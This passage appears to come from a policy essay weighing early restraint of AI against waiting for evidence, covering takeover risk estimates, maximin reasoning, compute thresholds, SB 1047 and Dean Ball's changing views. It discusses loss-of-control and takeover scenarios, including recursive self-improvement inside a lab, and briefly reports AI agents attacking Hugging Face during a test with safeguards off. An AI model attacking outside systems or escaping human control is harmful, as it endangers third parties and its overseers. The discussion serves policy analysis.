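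Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the American government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, is also worried and also distrusts the numbers. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the text of three lectures, he says nobody has a quantitative model of an AI takeover or a set of comparable events to count, so any figure is subjective. His own is roughly even odds if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and he hopes the real probability is much lower. Both men want to act without a reliable number. A sceptic would rather collect more evidence first, so anyone arguing for acting early has to explain why the evidence will not arrive in time.

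### Thresholds that nobody can see

In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares compare brains to support their claim that nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and otherwise very similar, with no extra part that makes people clever, so there is a smooth path from one to the other. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, which chimpanzees are nowhere near doing. Someone examining only the brains would struggle to say where along that path a trip to the Moon became possible. According to the book, AI engineers have a similar problem because they cannot predict a new system's specific abilities before running it. If AI has a threshold of this kind, they cannot plan to stop just short of it.

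Yudkowsky and Soares name one candidate, the point at which AI systems can do all of AI research. Each generation of systems could then build a better one, a loop known as *recursive self-improvement*. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a decent chance that development gets out of control at that point. They add that this could in theory happen inside a laboratory without warning to anyone outside.

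The comparison with brains shows that a gradual change in a mind can have enormous consequences, but not that AI has such a threshold, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know whether it does. The comparison also fits poorly with the idea that the threshold could be crossed unnoticed. Human brains reached roughly their present size well over 100,000 years before the Moon landing, and farming, cities and steam engines came in between. A chimpanzee watching all this would have had plenty of warning. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that AI systems need only minutes to copy what they learn, which might shorten the interval enormously, and that the chimpanzee could have done nothing with the warning.

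The quietness matters as much as the unknown location, because a society that could count on smaller disasters first could simply wait for them.

### The missing fire alarm

Even if signs of danger appear, people may not agree on what they mean. Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who feigned indifference. The students judged whether there was an emergency by watching one another,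 while everyone was trying to look calm.

Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave when it sounds because they know everyone else has heard it too, so they won't look foolish. He predicts that AI will produce warning signs, but that none short of AGI itself will convince everyone it is time to act.

One reason to act before there is proof is that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one. In addition, AI engineers will always find their work difficult, because companies pay them to do whatever is difficult with current tools.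 When a machine does something impressive, sceptics can reply that the task was easier than it looked, as they could after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997.

Experts' forecasts also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, some forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 44 years. Others forecast when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance only after 121 years.

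Yudkowsky's historical examples are all of experts who expected too little, but AI researchers have also expected too much. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This history is a good reason to doubt that anybody will know the date of AGI in advance, but no reason to think the date is near.

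In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies tested Yudkowsky's prediction by signing an open letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing AI progress so that safety work can keep up. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. A fire alarm also works by creating common knowledge. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories "don't want a pause". AI employees can now discuss slowing down without embarrassment, which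 Yudkowsky did not expect, but they still do not agree that it is time to slow down.

Yudkowsky also asked for much less in the essay than he does today. In 2017 he wanted people to start work on *alignment*, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he argued that if astronomers saw aliens due to reach Earth in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. Research is cheap, so little is lost by starting decades early. Halting AI development that early would sacrifice far more, so the essay supports early preparation better than early prohibition.

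### Choosing the best worst case

Matthew Tokson, an American law professor, offers a rule for decisions in which nobody can calculate the odds. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he recommends *maximin*, which means comparing the worst outcome of each policy and choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. For AI, the comparison looks like this:

| Policy | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous | Worst case |
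|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | Large benefits soon | Extinction | Extinction |
| Restraint | Benefits late or lost | Survival, with benefits late or lost | Benefits late or lost |

Maximin favours restraint because losing the benefits is better than extinction. One objection is that the rule ignores how unlikely the worst case may be. Somebody who always followed it would never fly to another city for a better job, because the flight might crash, while the worst outcome of staying at home is keeping the old job.

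Tokson avoids this by applying the rule only where there is a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. Somebody then has to judge whether the risk is trivial, which again requires an estimate of probability. Tokson thinks this can be estimated roughly by multiplying the chance that AI comes to exceed human abilities in general, the chance that such an AI has aims that conflict with human interests, and the chance that it then wipes out humanity. For the last, he suggests looking at what humans have done to less capable species, whose extinction rate has risen to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

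The result depends heavily on the estimates. Multiplying chances of 50%, 50% and 40% gives a 10% risk of extinction, while 10% for each gives 0.1%. Tokson can reply that maximin requires only that the risk exceed some minimum, and that showing a risk is more than trivial is easier than measuring it. When Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and explained that he meant about 10%, the physicist Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

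According to Tokson, most AI experts in one survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. More recently, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*. However, that survey counted a loss of as little as $100 billion as a catastrophe, so it provides little evidence about extinction.

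The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it sensible only under unusual conditions. The person choosing must have good reason to set probabilities aside, care little about gains beyond the safe minimum, and face some possible outcomes that are hardly acceptable. Extinction clearly meets the last condition. The second is much more doubtful, because a patient with an incurable disease cares a great deal about a cure that AI might find.

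Maximin therefore works best for measures that give up little. Tokson's example was SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. He accepts that regulation may be wrong if it would probably prevent more benefit than harm. Anyone who proposes a long halt has to make that comparison.

### Who has to prove what

Another way to act without proof of danger is to make the developer prove safety, as in the scheme that Rodriguez compares to building a skyscraper. Drug companies already have to show a regulator that a new medicine is safe enough and that it works, and aircraft manufacturers have to show that a new design meets safety standards. The rule matters most when the evidence is missing or ambiguous, because it keeps a product off the market that would go on sale if the regulator had to prove danger.

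Lord Hunt, a former British minister, supports a rule of this kind for superintelligence. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he backs a call to stop research until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can proceed safely and controllably. As a precedent, he cites Britain's standards for in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which he describes as regulating a technology before it had fully materialised. But the first IVF birth was in 1978 and Parliament did not legislate until 1990, so IVF is a better precedent for licensing a technology than for acting before anybody knows how it works.

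Medicines are also much easier to test. A drug company begins with small doses in a few volunteers, and a poisonous drug would not threaten society. If a superintelligent system is as dangerous as Hunt fears, the first realistic test could cause the catastrophe. The developer would have to prove the system safe from theory, or from the behaviour of weaker systems that may not resemble it. If Irving is right that the main disputes will stay open until it is too late, Hunt's consensus cannot be reached in time and his moratorium becomes an indefinite ban.

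Hunt could reasonably reply that this is how the rule should work. If engineers can't calculate a bridge's strength, nobody lets them open it. But legislators should know whether developers can meet the burden of proof that the rule imposes. Developers can meet it for dangers that testers can measure, such as whether a model helps people make a virus, and then carry on. Nobody can currently meet it for loss of control over a superintelligence, so in that case the rule needs the same justification as a prohibition.

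### Dangers on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because both acting and not acting carry risks. If a regulator keeps a medicine off the market until its safety is beyond doubt, some patients die of the disease it would have treated. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues similarly that a ban on AI systems that could design a deadly virus would also stop people from using them to design a vaccine, deflect an asteroid or prevent runaway climate change.

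This objection defeats maximin in its pure form. Somebody can always imagine a pandemic that kills everyone because a halt prevented an AI from finding the vaccine. Restraint and development then have the same worst case, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. People still have to judge which disaster is more likely.

The comparison often favours restraint, but not always. On the specialists' estimate of 0.0228% a year, the chance that an engineered pandemic kills everyone is about 0.23% over ten years. If better AI would have removed that risk entirely, and a ten-year halt gives up all of that protection, the halt still makes extinction less likely if it lowers the danger from AI by more than 0.23 percentage points. Irving puts that danger at 50%, so reducing it by one two-hundredth would be enough. For someone who puts it at 0.1%, even a perfectly effective halt would make extinction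 more likely.

The halt is harder to justify if AI would have prevented some ordinary deaths. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would have saved one in a hundred of them, a ten-year halt would lead to 6 million more deaths. Lowering the chance of losing all 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives on average, enough to outweigh those deaths. If AI would have saved half of the people who die, the halt would lead to 300 million more deaths, and it would have to lower the chance of extinction by nearly four percentage points to make up for them.

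Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose odds nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also count what the precautions cost. A case for restraint that counts those costs survives his objection, but its defenders need at least a rough idea of how large the danger is and how much a halt would reduce it.

### Was 2023 too early?

Not knowing where the threshold is gives people no reason to restrain AI now in particular. Nobody knew where it was in 1997 or 2017 either, and nobody may ever know. If this were a reason to stop, people should have stopped long ago.

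An open letter from March 2023 is one test case. In it, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, the historian Yuval Harari and Russell, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories wanted to use the time to develop safety protocols and rules. The letter warned of floods of propaganda, job losses from automation, and machine minds that might eventually outnumber and replace humans. No laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

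Critics of the letter can point out that developers have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 without an existential catastrophe. In that sense the request was too early. Supporters can answer that the pause was meant to give society time to prepare, which it still has not done. In their letter of July 2026, the employees complained that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development. Work on those tools could have begun three years sooner, although a six-month pause with no plan for enforcing it might well have produced nothing.

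Safe years like those since 2023 can make it less likely that AI has a dangerous threshold, even as the risk from the next generation of models rises. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that AI has no such threshold and a 50% chance that it has one, which is equally likely to lie at any of the next twenty generations. The first generation then has a 2.5% chance of crossing it. After ten safe generations, the probability that a threshold exists falls to 33%, because half of the places where it could have been are ruled out. But if it exists, it must lie in the ten generations that remain, so the chance that the next one crosses it rises to 3.3%.

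The critics are right that safe years should make people less confident that there is any danger, but the next system can still be riskier than the last. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #194* (November 2026) that someone who gives disaster in 2027 a real chance should lose some credibility if the year passes quietly, but that the quiet year would not refute the warning.

The result depends on how far away the threshold might be. If it could lie anywhere in the next thousand generations, the hazard of each generation stays near 0.05% after ten safe ones. Advocates of a halt therefore need more than ignorance about the threshold; they need some reason to think it may be close. They have a better reason now than the signatories had in 2023. The employees' letter says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which is the threshold that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.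 The companies might be wrong, but their belief is some evidence that the threshold is close.

### Preparing, slowing down or prohibiting

Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, wants the most restrictive measure, though he would let other AI development continue. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he argues that people control nuclear weapons as tools, whereas a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives, and no technical method of controlling it is in sight. If none can be found, he argues, slowing down only postpones the disaster.

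Legislators have begun to take up the idea. On 8 September 2026, British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the country to seek a worldwide ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes similar legislation in the United States, backed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

A ban limited to superintelligence is hard to apply when no one knows the threshold at which a system becomes superintelligent. Miotti proposes such a ban in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, which describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. A developer might discover that a system fits this description only after building it. To be safe, the law would have to forbid something earlier and easier to measure, such as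 training runs above a certain size, which would also stop many systems that would have been harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that consequence when they call for a halt to all frontier development. Miotti promises that other AI work could continue, but this would be harder to ensure under the broader law.

Christiano's proposal is milder. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to stop later if it must. This version best answers the objection about dates because it doesn't require the threshold to be near, only that the means of stopping take longer to build than any warning would allow. If the danger proves remote, society will have lost some time but gained a capacity it may need later. The employees' letter asks only for the means of stopping, so people who see no present need to slow down can support it too.

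But preparation gives little protection if the next system is the dangerous one. In November 2026 Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said that action "can't wait until 2027", and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no company wants to stop alone. If Hinton is right about the time left, governments may have to impose a halt with the crude powers they already have.

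## The case for waiting until the technology settles

Many opponents of early restraint fear that kind of crude halt. They expect governments to misjudge a technology that is still changing, restrict the wrong part of it, and find the mistake hard to undo. They can hold this view and still consider AI dangerous. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who has made the case in most detail, puts the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90% and considers AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat.

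### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, they have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. A strict law on dust would have done nothing about crashes, exhaust fumes or suburbs where people can't manage without a car. By the time those problems were obvious, millions of people already depended on driving.

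The *Collingridge dilemma* supports both sides of the dispute over AI. Those who want to wait can point out that the commission worried about the wrong harm, but evidence about the suburbs arrived only after builders had finished them, which is a reason to act.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct, and to keep alternatives available in case the first choice turns out badly. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. By his standard, delaying a model's release is better than publishing it for anyone to download, because a developer can still release a delayed model later but nobody can recall downloaded copies. A permanent ban is also hard to correct, though less so than extinction. Collingridge's advice therefore favours mild, temporary limits over both a permanent ban and unrestrained release, provided that the limits really are temporary,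 which Ball doubts.

### How an early rule could do lasting harm

Ball advised the White House on AI in 2025 and was the main author of its AI Action Plan. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours that September, he said nobody yet knows enough about what form AI will take, or about its economics, to take ambitious steps. AI companies might end up selling an interchangeable product, as electricity utilities do, or they might dominate their market as Standard Oil once did, and the two outcomes would call for different laws.

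His larger worry is *path dependence*, in which an early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt. Once a rule is in force, companies design their products around it, and those that can afford to comply gain an advantage over those that cannot. Officials build careers on enforcing it. These companies and officials then have reasons to defend the rule even if its original purpose has gone. *Lock-in* occurs when changing course becomes practically impossible.

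Lawmakers might, for instance, concentrate on AI systems that escape human control and neglect the concentration of power, which Ball considers the most serious long-term risk. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball observes that rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them and workers to pay taxes. With autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres, they might need neither. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball describes companies whose owners hand decisions to AI systems because human managers slow the business down. No system disobeys anyone in that scenario, so a law against disobedient AI would not help.

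A law aimed at the wrong danger could also make the real danger worse. If only the richest companies could meet a safety rule, the rule might end models that anyone can download and modify, which spread power more widely. Ball told Wiblin that such models might themselves turn out to be terrible, but he doesn't claim to know, and he sees that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

He also fears the institutions that a strict law would create. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate from late 2025, he argued that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban would therefore have to exempt some approved group, which would then have a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one. He also expected any legal definition of superintelligence to cover systems people would want, such as one that had solved the open problems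 of mathematics and was speeding up other sciences.

His opponent, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, replied that the law need not define superintelligence if developers have to prove safety, as drug companies do. Regulators responded to thalidomide by requiring tests for side effects of every kind, not by banning drugs that cause missing limbs. Ball answered that aviation regulators check things such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that an aeroplane will never crash.

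The turbine example is the best part of Ball's case. Engineers can write a standard for blades because they have built many similar engines and know which properties matter. Nobody has a comparable list of properties for AI systems, and a list that suited this year's systems might not suit next year's.

However, technologies also become locked in without legislation. The economist Robin Cowan traced the dominance of one type of nuclear reactor, cooled by ordinary water, largely to the American navy's early choice of it for submarines. Experience with that design then made it cheaper to continue than to switch, although some engineers preferred alternatives. In the same way, some options close while governments wait, because AI companies build data centres, their customers come to depend on them, and they acquire money for lobbying. Ball himself worries about an OpenAI worth $50 trillion.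 He therefore needs to show that bad laws are harder to reverse than bad industries, which seems doubtful for a law with an expiry date.

### A threshold that aged badly

Limits on training compute are the clearest example of an AI rule that technical change can undermine. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, by the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

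6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 1047 set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, so it would not have covered a model whose training compute fell between the two thresholds. Such thresholds are attractive because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and small companies know that the law does not affect them.

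Better engineering weakens such a threshold, just as it weakens a cap on computing power. Suppose engineers halve the computing power needed for a given capability each year. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations when the law passed takes an eighth of that three years later, and a developer can reproduce it without coming near the threshold. Lowering the threshold would help, but the law would then also cover more and more models that had become ordinary.

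Rules are harder to repair after a change of method. From late 2024, companies began to release *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Much of their extra ability comes from computing done when somebody asks a question, which a count of training operations misses. Leicht's July 2025 essay *A Moving Target* describes how EU lawmakers kept writing rules for technology that had since changed. They first regulated AI products by use. When general-purpose models became important, they added compute thresholds at the last minute, and then reasoning models made those confusing too. Leicht compares this to the British guns at Singapore, which were set up for an attack by sea when the Japanese army came overland.

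Leicht doubts that officials could see such changes coming. They might watch where companies install computer chips, but the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, so they would learn little about the next method. They could instead wait for effects on jobs or growth, which are easier to interpret, but a new method might change what AI can do almost overnight, long before the change appeared in economic statistics.

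Even so, the failure of compute thresholds is better evidence against one kind of rule than against early rules in general. The EU's law lets officials amend its thresholds. Ball prefers rules for companies to rules for models, because a company at the frontier remains covered whichever method it uses. Regulators could also measure what training achieves instead of what goes into it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes thresholds based mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Greater efficiency would not distort this measure as it distorts a count of operations. But a model can improve at long reasoning without improving at predicting text, so a perplexity threshold could also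 become outdated.

### What heavy regulation cost nuclear power

People often cite nuclear power as a warning about overregulation. American reactors became much more expensive during the 1970s and 1980s, while safety rules multiplied and often changed during construction. A 2020 study in *Joule* by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Some of these costs probably came from rules, since builders who have to redo work to meet a changed rule need more supervision. The cost of the building that encloses the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. The study therefore supports the claim that regulation was expensive, but not that it caused the whole increase.

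Giving up a technology's benefits can cost a country even more. When Germany closed reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

These results are a good reason to count the harm done by restraint, but they are weaker evidence about *early* restraint. Germany closed its reactors decades after the technology had matured, in response to a disaster abroad, and many of the costly American changes followed the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Legislators who wait for visible harm may also end up writing rules in reaction to a disaster. South Korea repeatedly built similar reactors and its construction costs fell, which suggests that stable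 designs and stable rules are cheaper. Ball's side can fairly cite that example, although a country cannot have a stable design before engineers have found one.

The comparison with AI is inexact in other ways. A new rule may force a reactor builder to tear out concrete, whereas an AI developer can often add a test or a filter to a model for far less money. Economists know roughly how many people die when coal replaces nuclear power, but not how many would die because a slower AI industry failed to make medical discoveries. No reactor accident could have killed everyone, so the German calculation leaves out the outcome that matters most in the argument about AI.

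### The three beliefs behind SB 1047

SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold it back if it carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The bill's measure of such harm included damage of $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Shortly before that, Ball, in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, called the bill premature and asked what a person would have to believe to think that it could not wait. He named three beliefs and argued that all of them had to be true:

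1. Future models will leap from doing almost no harm to being capable of catastrophe.
2. Those models will be uncontrolled.
3. Governments will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap the most plausible of these. If a model suddenly became useful for hacking, a mediocre attacker could do enormous damage by finding one valuable target with weak defences. He was less worried about biological weapons, because an attacker also needs equipment and has to carry out many physical steps. But he accepted that AI could help a determined group.

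He considered four ways in which a dangerous model might be uncontrolled, and any one of them would be enough.

| Route | Ball's reply |
|---|---|
| The developer of the first dangerous model lets anyone download it | Training would cost billions of dollars, and hardly anyone with that much money would be so reckless |
| The developer keeps the model on its own servers but controls it badly | The company can watch how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it |
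| Other companies soon release a downloadable equivalent | Firms such as Meta have investors to answer to and test their models |
| A hostile group or state builds its own | Few could afford to, and a Californian law would not deter them anyway |

Ball did not think government would be indifferent to the danger. He pointed out that the American government took radical control of daily life within weeks during the Covid-19 pandemic. It also has emergency powers over industry that he thought would allow it to seize the laboratories' computers, "and even the office furniture". California's legislature had nearly passed SB 1047 without any proof of danger, so he expected it to act quickly once there was proof.

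Urgency requires three beliefs to be true at once, but one of them makes the other two more likely, because a sudden leap would leave developers less prepared and governments with less time. If each belief had an even chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would therefore be higher than the 12.5% expected if they were independent. Having four routes also raises the chance that at least one occurs. If each independently had a 10% chance, that combined chance would be 34%.

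The claim about indifference is too strict, because a government could be alarmed and still fail. Its departments might disagree, or it might take a year to write a law when it had only six months. Ball's pandemic example shows that governments can move fast once they are frightened, but they locked down after the virus had spread around the world, and a similar delay with AI might be too long.

His table of routes also has a gap. Monitoring customers does not help when a system acts against its developer's wishes inside the laboratory, because there is no customer to cut off. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about this danger most.

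Ball's argument is better against existential risk than against SB 1047 in another respect, because $500 million in damage is tiny compared with human extinction. If AI systems become able to cause the smaller harm years before they can cause the larger one, governments will have those years to act. Anyone who believes in an existential leap has to think that systems could go from being able to cause the smaller harm to being able to cause the larger one before anyone responded. So Ball's case, too, depends heavily on whether AI disasters come in graded sizes.

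### What changed Ball's mind

Ball wrote in 2024 that he would not necessarily be shocked if evidence of catastrophic risk appeared soon. A year later he supported SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047. Wiblin attributes the change to the new abilities of reasoning models. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

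Ball did ask for evidence, receive some and then accept a rule, but the evidence may not be what changed his position, because the bill had changed too. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and lacks SB 1047's duty to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Ball might have supported a bill this mild in 2024. He also had not specified beforehand which observation would persuade him, so a critic could not have held him to it if he had decided to keep waiting.

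By spring 2026 Ball was also worried about waiting too long. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model with extraordinary hacking abilities, and officials in Washington were suddenly paying attention. Ball argued in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that markets and lawsuits often deal poorly with unlikely catastrophes, so they often require deliberate regulation. He said he had long feared that politicians would panic once the danger became visible and demand much stricter rules than he thought they needed. This fear complicates the case for waiting for evidence, because the evidence may itself cause the panic.

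In June 2026, Ball announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was joining the company, where he now leads a team that studies how society should adapt to AI. He says he writes in his own name, but he has an interest in how governments treat his employer. Still, his warnings have become stronger. In September he wrote that experts cannot, or soon will not be able to, give robust assurances that the most advanced systems won't do dangerous and unpredictable things. He called it madness to race towards such systems and asked for international coordination, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). A month later he told an audience at Harvard that he expects much of the governance of frontier AI to "be built in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent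 Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

He still does not advocate strict laws. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the Harvard lecture in a student magazine, reports that he prefers incentives and agreements with companies to direct regulation. He fears that a strict prohibition would drive dangerous work underground, as the war on drugs did with narcotics. In 2024 he thought there was time to wait. His remaining objection, in late 2026, is mostly about which policy tools governments should use.

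### Distrust of doom probabilities

Other critics think the case for urgency relies on invented numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people trust probabilities because they normally come from a tested method, such as an insurer's count of past fires. There is no comparable set of past events for human extinction by AI. In their 2024 Normal Tech essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they reject comparisons with earlier technological revolutions and mass-casualty accidents because neither can show whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

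Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who impose burdensome rules must be able to explain their reasons. In their view, a forecaster's guess does not supply those reasons. They republished the essay in Normal Tech in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding in a preface that the new estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. They support numerical forecasts on most other subjects.

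They are right that nobody should treat 10% as a measurement. But a danger can be large even if nobody has measured it, and Christiano wants to slow down even though he distrusts the numbers as much as they do. Low estimates are just as hard to justify. When asked for his probability of doom in the debate with Tegmark, Ball said 0.01%, and he later explained that he had made it up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. The political argument also has a limit, since liberals have always allowed the state to stop people from endangering others who never agreed to the risk.

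Researchers can at least test forecasts of smaller disasters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems forecast harms from AI ranging from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If their forecasts of smaller losses prove accurate, that will be some reason to trust their forecasts of larger ones. That reason would be much weaker if the worst disasters have different causes from the smaller ones, such as a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

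In a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, two longtime critics of environmental alarmism, who say they have no special expertise in AI, criticize the use of extinction as the standard. They discuss a RAND study which concluded that AI could not exterminate humanity with nuclear weapons because there are too few warheads, but might do so by secretly manufacturing powerful greenhouse gases. They ask why a system able to take over so much industry could not make more warheads. More importantly, they point out that a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if people survived it. They want regulators to study how people might misuse AI, because those dangers resemble ones we already know and have familiar remedies.

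They also argue that every prominent case of misbehaviour by AI systems came from tests that pushed models to their limits, much as test pilots push a new aircraft. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test for which the company had switched off its usual safeguards. It is fair to be cautious about drawing conclusions from this incident about commercial products. But Hugging Face was a real company outside the test, so the attack is evidence that the test was poorly contained.

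Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes a similar demand for evidence. It praises the physicists who checked in 1942 whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and found that the reaction would lose heat faster than it produced it. This precedent arguably favours restraint, because the physicists had their answer three years before the first test, whereas people who want to restrain AI complain that nobody can yet make an equivalent check for a superhuman system.

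### Resilience in place of restraint

Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative to restraint is *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and expects its effects to unfold over decades, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They argue that restricting access to powerful models would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a single failure could do more damage. They want governments to strengthen defences outside the models instead. A fraudulent email is hard to detect when an AI system is writing it, but an email provider can still block it.

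Building resilience makes sense while the technology is unsettled, because a government can improve its defences without knowing which kind of AI will come next. Ball recommends similar defences against engineered viruses. Companies that make DNA would check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, and health agencies would watch for outbreaks. He admits that an attacker could evade screening by splitting an order into short pieces, and he relies on later defences to catch what earlier ones miss.

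Imperfect defences can be strong when combined. If three independent checks each stop 95% of attacks, only one attack in 8,000 gets past all of them. That is excellent protection against ordinary crime. Whether it is enough against an attack that nobody could recover from depends on the number of attempts. With 1,000 attempts a year, the annual chance that at least one succeeds would be about 12%. The checks also may not be independent, since an attacker clever enough to beat one is more likely to beat the others.

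Loss of control is an even harder problem for this approach. Resilience helps before a catastrophe, because secure computers and good monitoring would make it harder for an AI system to seize power, but recovery requires people to still be in control. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a loss of control is unlikely enough that focusing on it is "actively counterproductive". They say this in the preface from October 2026, where they also promise an essay in favour of a "big tent" safety movement with a broader idea of safety. If they are wrong about the likelihood, resilience would need to be combined with restraint.

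### What has to settle

"Wait until things stabilise" can mean at least three different things, and each implies a different wait.

Settling can mean that the rate of progress becomes steady. This would help officials plan, but a steady rate can still be very fast. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold every year, and a legislator who knows this still doesn't know whether to regulate models, products or companies. A steady rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good law.

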